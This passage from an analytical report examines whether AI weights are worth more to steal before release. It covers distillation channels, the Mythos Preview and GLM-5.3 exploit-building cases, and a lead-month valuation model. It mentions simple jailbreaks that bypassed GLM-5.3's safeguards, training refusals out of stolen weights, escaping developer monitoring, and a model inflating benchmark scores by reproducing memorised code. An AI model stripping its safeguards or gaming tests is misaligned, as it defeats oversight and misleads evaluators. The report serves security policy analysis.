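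A competitor cannot train a model on a rumour. A rumour can help it decide where to spend its computing power, but only if its own model is already nearly good enough. OpenAI, for example, credited its decision to both the rumours and a step change in its model's performance.

An earlier case suggests the same thing. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. According to The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?*, the mathematician Xiao Ma then got the public ChatGPT 5.5 to disprove it too. The essay notes that outsiders don't know everything about how either result came about, so it is hard to say how much the announcement helped. The internal model may have been less far ahead of the public one on this problem than it had seemed.

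Developers also reveal a little about their methods. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* gives 28 August as the day the company began training the Navier–Stokes model, four days before the model started on the problem. Pretraining a large model takes far longer than that, so a rival can guess that OpenAI was refining a model it already had. Leech and colleagues conclude from the three hours of computing per result that the October results, unlike some earlier ones, didn't need thousands of agents working together.

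Such clues can help a rival avoid dead ends. SemiAnalysis observes that open models started much closer to the leaders in the era of reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, than in the era before. But outsiders could query o1-preview, so some of that closeness may come from its answers rather than the idea behind it. Nobody has a clean example of a rival catching up on hints alone.

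### Second-hand distillation

The remaining channel is a smaller model that the developer distilled from the unreleased one and sells. A rival can query the smaller model many times, with prompts it chooses, and distil some of what that model learned from the larger one. This requires no new methods, because ordinary distillation of a released model also picks up skills it inherited.

The clearest case is Meta's Llama 4 family. Meta trained Behemoth as a teacher for two smaller models, Scout and Maverick, and published their weights while Behemoth was still in training. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) calls the method codistillation. Lockwood, in *Llama 4*, puts Behemoth at about 2 trillion parameters and Maverick at 400 billion, and says that Meta abandoned Behemoth before release because it performed poorly. Outsiders therefore never got to query Behemoth, but anyone can download the models it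 taught. This shows that an unreleased model can give away some of its capabilities through its released students. It is weak evidence of how much, since Lockwood considers the whole family a failure and a leading rival would have had little reason to copy it.

SemiAnalysis reported in 2024 that Anthropic had finished Claude 3.5 Opus and kept it in-house to generate training data and grade answers for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* recounts. If so, every company distilling Sonnet, one of the best models on sale at the time, was also learning from Opus. But the report may be wrong. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied in January 2025 that a larger model had played any part in training Sonnet.

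How much gets through depends on two distillations in a row. Let $U$ be the unreleased model's score on some test and $S_0$ the score the smaller model would have reached without its help. The developer closes a share $r_1$ of that gap, and a rival then recovers a share $r_2$ of its own distance from the smaller model. The part of the rival's gain that comes from the hidden model is

$$r_1 \, r_2 \, (U - S_0)$$

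Suppose the unreleased model scores 80, the smaller model would have scored 50 without it, and the rival starts at 40. With $r_1 = 0.6$, the smaller model reaches 68, and with $r_2 = 0.3$, the rival gains 8.4 points by distilling it. The rival would have gained 3 of those points if the smaller model had been trained alone, so the other 5.4 come from the unreleased model. Distilling the unreleased model directly would have gained the rival 12 points. If the developer passes on much less to the smaller model, with $r_1 = 0.2$, the rival gains 4.8 points, of which only 1.8 come from the unreleased model.

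The numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that a rival recovers the same share from a weaker teacher as from a stronger one. Still, both shares are below 1 in any realistic case, so a rival learns less about a given skill second-hand than it would directly. The loss may not be large, because a developer distilling its own model has all the token probabilities and full reasoning traces, and nobody is trying to stop it. $r_1$ could therefore easily be higher than any share an outsider recovers.

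The developer controls which of an unreleased model's skills it passes on to the models it releases. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic trained Claude Opus 5 partly on data generated by other models, but deliberately kept cybersecurity tasks out of its training. The article doesn't name the other models, and they may all have been public. But a developer could leave out the same tasks when training a smaller model on an unreleased model's output, and a rival who distilled the smaller model would then learn little from it about hacking. Leaving skills out also makes the product weaker. A developer that withholds its best model for safety reasons can leave out the dangerous skills and keep most of the commercial value, whereas one that wants to protect its whole lead has to choose between improving its product and giving rivals less to copy.

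An unreleased model gives rivals almost nothing to train on until its developer releases another model that learned from it. Rivals can then collect billions of tokens from the released model in answer to their own questions. No other channel gives them this, so it is the one that matters most. Companies that sell smaller models while holding back their strongest may already have opened this channel, but nobody has measured how much leaks through it, and developers rarely disclose which models helped to train which.

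## How long a capability stayed exclusive when access was restricted

Claude Mythos Preview is the closest case to a natural experiment on withholding a model. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026, described one ability in which the model was far ahead, and gave access only to selected organisations. Less than six months later, Anthropic said an open-weight Chinese model had the same kind of ability.

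### Evidence for the leap

The capability here is building exploits, which are programs that use a software flaw to carry out an attack. Finding flaws is a separate skill that many models already had to some degree. According to Anthropic, employees with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit overnight and had a complete one by morning.

When Anthropic launched Mythos Preview, no public test was hard enough to measure its ability to develop exploits well. Two harder tests appeared within weeks, and *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on both. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, uses 41 since-repaired flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. A program checks each attempt against 16 steps that lead from triggering the flaw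 to full control. Mythos Preview got full control on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so on any flaw under the same conditions, although one did on two with the help of proprietary software.

The second test, ExploitGym, has 898 flaws and a two-hour limit. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157, while Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, succeeded on 15. A third test, Anthropic's own, measures how much money a model can steal from flawed financial contracts in a simulation. Mythos Preview stole $35 million, only about 75% more than the next model, so the size of its lead depends a good deal on the test.

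Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, though ExploitBench's developers checked those results. An outside review by Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho, 2026), also found a real jump. It put Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend for building exploits, but found the practical gain in finding flaws unclear. Older benchmarks had not shown the jump because leading models already scored close to the maximum on them.

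Anthropic's lead over its closest American competitor was a matter of weeks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out in April, solved 120 of the 898 problems in *ExploitGym*, about three quarters as many as Mythos Preview. It was also the second model to complete one of the full attack simulations run by the UK's AI Security Institute. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute took this as a sign that the gains were not limited to one family of models. Anthropic's lead over Chinese developers, who are the ones with a reason to steal the weights, lasted longer.

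### Who had access

Access to Mythos Preview came through Project Glasswing, a programme meant to let defenders find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic reported in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that its roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and that it was adding about 150 organisations. The launch partners that Anthropic (2026) named in April included Google, which builds the competing Gemini models, so at least one direct competitor could query the model with Anthropic's permission.

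A small group also reportedly had unauthorised access to Claude Mythos through an outside vendor's systems from 7 April, the day of the announcement (VPNCentral, *Unauthorized users reportedly accessed Anthropic's restricted Mythos cyber model through vendor environment*). Alger (2026) summarised a Bloomberg report about the group in *Unauthorized Users Accessed Claude Mythos, New Reports Suggest*. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating.

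If the report is right, strict exclusivity lasted less than a day. There is no public sign that a rival developer was behind the intrusion or trained a model on what the group obtained, and a few people using a model is very different from a distillation campaign. The episode matters more as a warning about restricted release, because the weak point was a vendor rather than Anthropic's own systems.

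### GLM-5.3 arrives

The Beijing company Z.AI (Zhipu AI in China) released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 13 June, nearly ten weeks after Anthropic's announcement. SecureWorld's *Alert* reported that GLM-5.2 performed roughly as well as Mythos in targeted tests of finding flaws. But CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged its hacking ability similar to that of the older Opus 4.6. Z.AI seems to have caught up first at finding flaws, where Ho had doubted that Mythos Preview offered much practical gain.

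GLM-5.3 followed on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.AI said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested its safety controls. Only selected security partners could use the model during that time. Z.AI then published the weights for anyone to download. Baptista and Chen of Reuters describe the launch as a challenge to Anthropic's approach and report Z.AI's argument that small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too.

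The gain over GLM-5.2 was large:

| Model | ExploitBench score | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24.4% | Z.AI |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | Z.AI |
| Claude Mythos 5, successor to Mythos Preview | 78.0% | Z.AI, for comparison |

GLM-5.3's score of 54.4% does not show that it had overtaken Mythos Preview, whose 21 out of 41 is 51%, because the two figures measure different things. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the newsletter The Batch, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% despite reaching the top tier on none of the 41 flaws. The percentage must therefore include credit for partial progress, so GLM-5.3 could score above 50% while completing far fewer than half of the attacks.

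Outside testers confirmed that GLM-5.3 was a big improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). In its 17 September assessment, CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

It is less clear whether GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, published on 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) noted that Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start before malicious actors had similar models, and wrote that "those models have now arrived." They also bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. The researchers work for Anthropic, which has an interest in making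 open-weight models look dangerous, but they were also reporting that their own company had lost its advantage.

Other evaluators ranked GLM-5.3 lower. In tests by the security firm Irregular, it completed three of 13 simulated attacks on computer networks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an openly available model but still behind the leading closed ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models from six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index of hacking skills. Counting back from August, that means January or February, before Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, so GLM-5.3 had not yet caught up with Mythos Preview on this broader measure.

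Memorisation also inflates scores on benchmarks built on known flaws, which affects every model here. In a separate Irregular test of finding flaws planted in open-source code, code that GLM-5.3 reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs the firm examined. Pogorelec (2026) notes in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models. Nobody knows whether memorisation inflates the scores of open and closed models equally.

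So the length of exclusivity depends on what counts as catching up:

| What others matched | First model to do so | Time after 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the exploit-building ability, by another American developer | GPT-5.5 | A few weeks |
| Finding flaws in targeted tests | GLM-5.2 | About 2 months |
| Building complete exploits, in Anthropic's judgement | GLM-5.3 | Just over 4 months to the announcement, just under 5 to the weights |
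| Hacking ability across Epoch AI's index | No open-weight model up to GLM-5.3 | More than 4 months |

The third row answers the question most fairly, because the ability to build exploits was Anthropic's stated reason for restricting the model. In an April statement quoted by Willison, Anthropic said it would "not be long before such capabilities proliferate", but it still underestimated the speed. On 22 May, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models at Mythos level would become widely available in 6 to 12 months, so late November at the earliest. Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights about three months after that forecast.

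### Where the skill came from

Z.AI says it trained the hacking ability itself. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, says the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), the company expanded its reinforcement learning and built synthetic environments for the model to practise in. The card calls the hacking ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected, while The Batch reports that Z.AI deliberately added data and environments that rewarded security work. Both can be true if the company aimed for the skill and was surprised by how quickly it came.

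The unchanged base model rules out the explanation that Z.AI simply pretrained a bigger or better model, but it doesn't rule out distillation, because fine-tuning on another model's answers is also post-training. Z.AI's statement would be accurate whether GLM-5.3 had learned from its own attempts, Claude's answers or both.

Z.AI's account is believable because building exploits suits reinforcement learning unusually well. A program can tell whether an attack worked, so the trainer doesn't need a human expert or a stronger model to judge it. Training material is also plentiful, since ExploitGym found 898 usable flaws in public software. A rival with enough chips can train on such tasks without seeing a leading model's answers.

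Distillation is still a serious possibility. The three US agencies that issued September's advisory named Z.AI among the companies running distillation campaigns. Mythos Preview was unavailable to Z.AI, but GPT-5.5 had been public since the spring, and Fable 5, which is in the same class as Mythos, was available without interruption for the six weeks before Z.AI announced GLM-5.3. That is much longer than Moonshot had before it launched K3. Lambert doubted that Fable 5 had affected K3 or GLM-5.2 but accepted that it could help later models, which include GLM-5.3.

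The problem with this explanation is that a distiller with ordinary accounts could have collected excellent coding sessions but few complete attacks. Fable 5 refused hacking requests, and The Batch notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploits. If GLM-5.3 had learned mainly from such coding sessions, its scores should have risen most in general coding and in finding flaws, and least in turning flaws into attacks. Instead, the model card reports that its security gains were largest in the later stages of turning a flaw into a finished exploit.

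Kimi K3 supports the same conclusion. The agencies accuse Moonshot as well as Z.AI, and K3 is a strong coding model that appeared only a month before GLM-5.3. Both companies had much the same American models to learn from, but K3 reached the top tier of ExploitBench on none of the 41 flaws. The obvious difference is that Z.AI trained for the skill. The comparison would be much weaker evidence if Moonshot had deliberately held K3 back, as it later did with K3.1 Pro.

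Distillation may have helped at an earlier stage, because GLM-5.3 started from the abilities of GLM-5.2, and some of those may have come from the answers of American models. But Z.AI was already strong in security before either model. In April, *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) used GLM 5.1's hacking ability as a counterexample to the White House's statement that distilled models do not match the full performance of the original. If Lebovic is right, even a developer that distils can surpass its teacher in a field where it does its own work.

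A third possibility is that all the leading developers were using similar training methods. GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview in the same month, presumably without any copying. Irregular found that GLM-5.3's results followed a progression it had already seen in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. If large amounts of reinforcement learning on long coding tasks reliably produce this skill, every company that does enough of it will develop the skill, which then spreads between companies as know-how.

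This explanation is hard to separate from Z.AI's own account, because the shared recipe would be the same reinforcement learning that Z.AI describes. The two accounts differ only on whether Z.AI would have thought of it alone. That difference hardly affects the value of stolen weights, since in both cases Z.AI reached the ability without Mythos Preview's weights or answers.

Distinguishing distillation from reinforcement learning matters, and it may be feasible. CNAS objected to a direct test because of the cost of training a whole Chinese model twice. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base, so a test would need to repeat only the post-training. A government institute could train GLM-5.2's published weights on automatically scored security tasks, with no teacher, and see how far the score rose from 24.4%. If it came near 54.4%, distillation would not be needed to explain GLM-5.3. A much lower score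 would be harder to interpret, because Z.AI may be better than the institute at this kind of training.

Anthropic and OpenAI could also publish how many security questions they received between June and August from accounts they link to Z.AI, and how many their models answered. A few thousand refused requests would nearly confirm Z.AI's explanation, while many answered ones would put it back in doubt. For now the evidence favours that explanation, though distillation probably contributed some of the general coding skill that the company built on.

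### Limits of the comparison

Restricting Mythos Preview kept its best-known ability out of open-weight models for a little under five months. People outside the programme could query similar models sooner than that, since Fable 5 went on general sale nine weeks after the April announcement and GPT-5.5 was already available by then. The case therefore shows what happens when one company withholds a model while it and its competitors sell others nearly as good. If every leading developer had withheld its best models, open-weight models might have taken longer to catch up.

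Rivals also learn more about a model in restricted release than about an unreleased one. Anthropic published what Mythos Preview could do, and academics then built public tests hard enough to measure it, so Z.AI knew what to aim for and could check its progress. A developer that kept a model secret would not give its rivals this help. However, the five months are counted from the announcement, and Anthropic had the model before then, so its head start was longer.

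Hacking may also be an unusually easy skill to catch up on because success can be checked automatically, which is also why Z.AI's account is plausible. The same is true of mathematics with computer-checked proofs and much of programming. Rivals have no automatic reward to train on for skills that only an expert can judge, such as choosing which research project is worth a year's work. Those skills would probably stay exclusive for longer if a developer withheld them, but no comparable case has tested that.

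Anthropic still had a lead when GLM-5.3 arrived. By Z.AI's own figures, the newer Mythos 5 already scored 78.0% on ExploitBench, and KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* cautions that GLM-5.3 is not stronger than Fable 5 overall. The level that Mythos Preview had reached in April was no longer exclusive, but by the time anyone could download a model with that kind of ability, Anthropic had a better one.

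## What stolen weights provide that outputs do not

A rival that had stolen the weights of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 would have had a model that could build exploits nearly five months before anyone could download a comparable one, GLM-5.3. It would also have had Mythos Preview's other capabilities. A rival with only ordinary accounts would have spent those months training on answers from other Claude models, few of which would have contained a working exploit.

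The two ways of copying differ on almost every point that matters to a rival:

| | Distilling a released model | Holding the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gained | Part of it, in the skills that the prompts bring out | All of it |
| Delay | Time to collect answers, then the rest of post-training | Time to get the model running |
| Main costs | Queries, and chips to train a student | The theft, and chips to run the model |
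| Dependence on the developer | Until the last query | None after the theft |
| What the developer can see | Every prompt, and the account that sent it | Possibly the theft, but nothing afterwards |
| What the developer can cut off | Accounts, and detail in the answers | Nothing |

Toner says distillation works only as part of a larger training pipeline and cannot copy a whole model. Stolen weights have a recovered share of 1 on every test, including tests of skills nobody has thought to ask about. In the experiments closest to a rival's situation, students recovered a share of between about 0.1 and 0.65. A thief also doesn't need its own pretrained model.

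Distillation is cheaper than stealing weights. Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens that K3 reads and $15 per million that it writes, modestly less than the leading American models cost. At those prices, the 290 to 720 billion tokens in Alibaba's alleged campaign would cost between $0.9 million and $11 million, depending on the mix of reading and writing. Nobody publishes what it costs to steal a frontier model, but probably few organisations could do it. For a company without an intelligence service behind it, distillation may be the only realistic option.

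The developer also keeps some control over a distiller. Sokhansanj points out that the model remains a black box to anyone querying it, and that developers can look for suspicious query patterns and shut down the accounts responsible. A developer can't recall stolen weights or make the stolen model's answers less informative. The thief gets no updates, though, and has to make any improvements itself.

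### Skills and uses the developer would refuse

A released model's public version can do less than the model itself. *Kimi K3* (Moonshot AI, 2026) reports that on SWE Marathon, a benchmark of long programming tasks, Claude Fable 5's safeguards passed requests to a weaker model on 35% of the tasks. On Moonshot's in-house coding benchmark, 10% of the tasks triggered the cybersecurity safeguard of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither benchmark was about hacking. Someone distilling Fable 5 on the same kind of work would therefore have collected some answers from the weaker model instead.

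Safeguards of this kind usually run as separate programs in the developer's service, so the thief wouldn't have to deal with them. Refusals that the developer trained into the model come with the weights, but a thief can train them out. An OpenAI employee quoted by Mowshowitz expected that turning K3 into a malicious coding agent would be "trivial since you have the weights". This matters most when a developer has withheld a model because of one dangerous skill, since a thief would want that skill most.

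The thief also escapes monitoring. Toner describes distillation as one of several kinds of misuse that developers watch for, along with cyberattacks and scams. The developer has no record of such misuse when it happens on a stolen copy. The thief's usage is also limited only by their own chips, and it doesn't reveal to a competitor what they are working on.

### A private teacher

The thief can train the stolen model further. Software for reinforcement learning on Kimi K3 was ready on the day Moonshot published the model's weights, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026). A thief could fine-tune a stolen model on its own data, adapt it to Chinese or to a particular industry, or use it as the starting point for its next model. None of this is possible through an ordinary API.

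The thief can also use the model as a teacher, with access that outsiders don't have. Song and Zheng (2026) call this white-box access in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*. At every point in text written by a student model, the teacher provides scores for all possible next tokens, including the one the student chose.

The scores for the alternatives are useful because a penalty on one word doesn't show the student which word would have been better. In the example of the poured coffee, the student writes "glass" and gets a penalty of 2.3. If that is the only signal, training lowers the score of "glass" and raises every other word's score in proportion to the probability the student gave it. The score of "cup", which had a probability of 0.40, rises by 0.92 (times the size of the training step). The score of a better word with a probability of 0.001 would rise by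 0.0023, or 1/400 as much. Song and Zheng note that such a word gets little direct correction, whereas matching the teacher's scores for the whole vocabulary shows the student every alternative.

On-policy distillation also takes less computing power. Thinking Machines Lab needed about 77,000 prompts to raise a student with 8 billion parameters from 60% to 70% on a competition mathematics test this way. It estimated that fine-tuning on a teacher's written answers would have taken about 2 million prompts. On-policy distillation used roughly a ninth of the computing power if the written answers already existed, and a thirtieth if the lab had to generate them. The lab extrapolated the 2 million figure from a trend, though, and the teacher was a finished version of the student's own base model, so a thief whose student came from a different family of models would probably save less.

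A thief can retrain the teacher to teach better. A strong model can be an unreliable guide to a weaker model's mistakes because it would rarely make them itself. Song and Zheng cite work on mathematical reasoning in which a teacher became less accurate at finishing a student's solution as the student's part grew longer. Some researchers address this by training the teacher on the student's unfinished attempts. This requires the teacher's weights, so a distiller working through an API can't do it.

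This gives a thief a way to profit from a model that is too expensive to run for customers. It can distil the stolen model into smaller ones and sell those, as Google does with its own Gemini models. The smaller models would also be harder to recognise as stolen than the original. And since the thief can choose new prompts at any time, it can distil the stolen model again whenever it needs a new product.

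### Models that speed up research

Test scores understate what some models are worth to a rival developer. They measure how well a model does a task, but a model that can do AI research also helps its owner build the next model. Toner says many researchers and chief executives think using AI this way could lead to a runaway feedback loop.

As a small example, Moonshot reports that late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's work on kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. Faster kernels let the team do more computation on the same chips, including when it trains later models.

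Suppose a stolen model made a rival's research 20% faster than the rival's own best model did. After using it for ten months, the rival would be two months ahead of where it would otherwise have been. It would keep those two months even after its own models overtook the stolen one, whereas a better score on a coding test brings no such lasting gain by itself.

A speed-up of this size requires many chips to run the experiments that the model proposes. Gavin Leech, quoted by Mowshowitz, argued that Moonshot lacks the computing power for automated research to explain K3's benchmark gains. The rivals with the most chips therefore have the most to gain from a research model, but they are also the most likely to catch up on their own.

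Apart from enabling distillation, releasing a model makes its weights less valuable to steal because rivals can rent the model for research. Through an API, they can have it write kernels or debug training code. Renting is an imperfect substitute for having the weights, since the developer can refuse the work, read the prompts and close the account, but it gives rivals some of the research speed-up without theft. Nobody outside the developer can rent an unreleased model, so even a rival that learned nothing from distillation would have a reason to prefer stealing the weights before release.

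### Size, chips and age

The size of a weights file is a smaller obstacle to theft than it sounds. The chip maker AMD (2026) gives the size of K3's file as approximately 1.56 terabytes. K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, stored mostly at 4 bits each, account for 1.4 terabytes of that, and would take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each. A connection of one gigabit per second would move the published file in about three and a half hours, or in two weeks if a thief used only a hundredth of that speed to avoid attention. Mowshowitz puts K3's size near the bottom of the possible range for Mythos, so the files of the best American models may be considerably bigger.

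Many organisations could also run one copy. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, reports that K3 barely fits on a single server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips and needs at least 16 of the older B200s. On 16 newer chips, it wrote 118 tokens per second for a single user, or 370 with a small model that drafts text for K3 to check.

Serving customers is much harder. Moonshot recommends running K3 on systems of 64 or more chips. Shen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* that the company stopped taking new subscriptions three days after the launch because demand had nearly reached its capacity. Many users also found K3 noticeably slower than the best American models. Moonshot designed K3 and knew how to run it efficiently, so a thief with a stolen model of the same size and no more chips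 would run into the same limits.

A shortage of chips also limits large-scale research. OpenAI's agents used about 130 billion output tokens on the Navier–Stokes problem. Generating that many in a single K3 conversation at 370 tokens per second would take about 11 years. A server handles many conversations at once, so the work would take much less time than that, but a thief with a few servers still couldn't repeat it quickly. The shortage matters least for a thief who wants the model for occasional hard problems, for a few hacking operations or as a teacher for another model.

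The thief also needs know-how. K3's design breaks with most of what existing software assumes about a model, so vLLM had to redesign how it stores and reuses earlier computation. In the days before the release, vLLM (2026) described working with Moonshot, Nvidia and AMD to prepare for it, with Moonshot contributing code. A thief with an unreleased model would get no such help. Moonshot AI also warns that K3's output may become "highly unstable" if the software around it fails to pass its earlier reasoning back to it. A thief would have to discover problems like this by trial and error.

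A competent developer could probably solve these problems in weeks. A thief already inside the company's systems could also take the software that runs the model, which is tiny compared with the weights. Lacking the know-how is therefore more likely to delay a thief than to stop one.

A stolen copy loses value over time, however well the thief runs it, because the developer and everyone else keep improving their models. In Anthropic's judgement, a copy of Mythos Preview taken in April would have lost its advantage over freely downloadable models in building exploits by the end of August. Further training can slow this loss, and the thief keeps the results of any research done in the meantime. But AI now advances faster than it did a few years ago, so a copy probably goes out of date sooner.

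### The case for stealing after release

There are decent reasons to think a thief does better to steal a model after its release than before. Before release, outsiders may not know whether the model is any good. Meta withheld Behemoth because it performed poorly, and anyone who had stolen it would have got about two trillion parameters of little use. After release, benchmark results, thousands of users' opinions, and documentation on how to prompt the model and connect it to tools are available for free. The thief can also check that its copy is running properly by sending the same questions to the copy and to the official service.

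This argument is strongest for a thief who can steal only once. The Chinese leadership in *AI 2027* is in that position and waits for a better model. Such a thief would waste its chance by taking the wrong file, so knowing what the model can do is valuable.

A thief who takes the right file before release is usually no worse off than one who takes it afterward. Once the developer releases the model, the early thief can also read the documentation and compare its copy with the official service, and it has had the use of the model in the meantime. It can test the model within days of getting it running, without waiting for published benchmarks. The early thief is at a real disadvantage only if the developer makes large improvements between the theft and the release, and even then it may be able to repeat some of that training itself.

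A thief can sometimes steal a model whose approximate value is known and that few others can use. Outsiders knew roughly what Mythos Preview's weights were worth from Anthropic's account and the public tests, but most of them could not query the model. A model in restricted release may therefore be the best target for a thief who can steal only once. A model that the developer keeps secret is a riskier choice because its value is harder to judge, and one that is never released will never come with documentation.

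### Whether the premium changes what to protect first

Toner writes in testimony that people in the field broadly regard the weights of frontier models as the highest-priority intellectual property for AI companies to protect. The testimony doesn't distinguish between released and unreleased models, but that distinction probably doesn't affect how weights rank against other secrets, because the weights of a released model still give a thief its full capability, the skills it refuses to use for the public, and a private teacher model for distillation.

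After weights, algorithmic secrets are probably the most valuable thing to steal. A rival can apply a stolen training method to every model it builds afterwards, whereas stolen weights go out of date. For a rival with many chips and a good team, one important method could be worth more than a copy of an older model. The method would be worth less to a group that can't train a large model. Whether a model has been released does little to settle which is worth more, since its ordinary answers don't reveal how its developer trained it.

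Release matters more when a company decides which of its models to protect first. A developer that sells one model and keeps a better one for its own research should guard the internal one more closely, which means securing the research servers where its staff use it every day. Toner warns that too narrow a focus on distillation could draw attention away from break-ins and insiders. This warning applies especially to such a company, because blocking suspicious accounts protects only the models it sells.

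## How much more the weights are worth before release

A thief who steals a model's weights before release gets to use the model for longer than one who steals them afterwards, and this would be true even if distillation didn't work. A simple calculation can separate the value of the extra time from the value of holding a model that nobody can distil. The calculation is only illustrative, because its inputs are guesses and it assumes that the thief only wants to close the gap with the leaders.

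### Measuring a theft in lead-months

Suppose a rival trails a developer's new model by $G$ months and would close that gap evenly, by its own efforts, in $L$ months. After $t$ months the remaining gap is

$$g(t) = G\left(1 - \frac{t}{L}\right)$$

Stealing the weights closes a rival's gap immediately, so the theft is worth that gap added up over the time it would have lasted. The unit is the lead-month, which is a one-month gap closed for one month. If the gap without theft starts at $G = 6$ months and falls steadily to zero over $L = 6$ months, it averages $G/2 = 3$ months, so stealing the weights today is worth $GL/2 = 18$ lead-months.

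Now suppose the developer releases the model $T$ months from now. Distillers need another $d$ months to collect answers and train on them, and distillation then removes a share $r$ of whatever gap remains. From then on a theft closes a smaller gap, because the rival would have closed part of it anyway. The value of a theft $s$ months from now, provided it happens before distillation takes effect, is

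$$V(s) = \frac{G(L-s)^2}{2L} - r\,\frac{G(L-T-d)^2}{2L}$$

The first term is the gap still left on the day of the theft, and the second is the part of that gap that distillation would have closed. If $T + d$ is longer than $L$, the rival catches up before distillation can help, so the second term is zero.

### Going early

With $G = L = 6$, $T = 3$, $d = 2$ and $r = 0.3$, distillation takes effect in month five. The rival is then one month behind and one month from catching up, so distillation closes only 0.15 lead-months. A theft today is worth 18 − 0.15 = 17.85 lead-months. On release day, three months from now, the remaining gap is worth 4.5 lead-months, so a theft is worth 4.5 − 0.15 = 4.35.

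| Release after | r | Theft today | Theft on release day | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0 | 18 | 12.5 | 5.5 |
| 1 month | 0.3 | 16.65 | 11.15 | 5.5 |
| 3 months | 0 | 18 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| 3 months | 0.3 | 17.85 | 4.35 | 13.5 |

A theft today is worth about four times as much as one on release day, a difference of 13.5 lead-months. The difference is the same whether or not distillation works, because it equals $GT(1 - T/2L)$, which doesn't contain $r$. All of it comes from having the model for three more months, during which the rival would have been furthest behind. The fourfold ratio is therefore weaker support than it seems for the idea that weights are worth most before release.

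Waiting also costs a thief lead time when the model is already on sale. At $r = 0.3$, a thief who waits three months to steal such a model loses about 12.5 lead-months. Thieves therefore generally gain by stealing early, and this gain is only weak evidence about the effect of release.

The value of the weights depends on whether and when the developer will release the model. Stealing them the day before release gains a thief almost as much as stealing them the day after, because in both cases distillers will have the model's answers within a day. If a developer was expected to release a model and then decides to keep it in-house, the weights become more valuable on the day of that decision.

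### What release takes away

To isolate distillation, the theft has to happen on the same day in both cases. If the developer never releases the model, a theft today is worth $GL/2$. If it releases the model today, the theft is worth

$$\frac{GL}{2}\left[1 - r\left(1 - \frac{d}{L}\right)^2\right]$$

With $G = L = 6$ and $d = 2$, that is 18 lead-months for the model that stays inside. For the released one it is 15.6 at $r = 0.3$ and 10.8 at $r = 0.9$. Dividing the first value by the second gives the premium for a model that nobody can distil:

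$$\frac{V_{\text{never released}}}{V_{\text{released today}}} = \frac{1}{1 - r\left(1 - d/L\right)^2}$$

A bigger gap $G$ makes any theft worth more, but it doesn't change the premium as a percentage, because $G$ drops out of the ratio. If distillation were instant, the ratio would be $1/(1-r)$, which is much too high for a rival that needs time to train.

The table gives the premium for $d = 2$. An entry of 15% means that a model's weights are worth 15% more if the model is never released than if it is released today.

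| Months to catch up alone (L) | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.65 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 3% | 8% | 11% |
| 6 | 5% | 15% | 41% | 67% |
| 9 | 6% | 22% | 65% | 120% |
| 12 | 7% | 26% | 82% | 167% |
| 24 | 9% | 34% | 120% | 310% |
| Any, with instant distillation | 11% | 43% | 186% | 900% |

The premium is small when rivals catch up quickly, however well distillation works. With $L = 6$ and $d = 2$, even perfect distillation, which closes the whole remaining gap, gives a ratio of only 1.8. This is because more than half of the 18 lead-months fall in the first two months, when the rival is furthest behind and still training its student. Release would halve the value of the weights only if the rival were both slow to catch up on its own and good at distilling. At $L = 12$, it would need an $r$ of 0.72.

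### Plausible values

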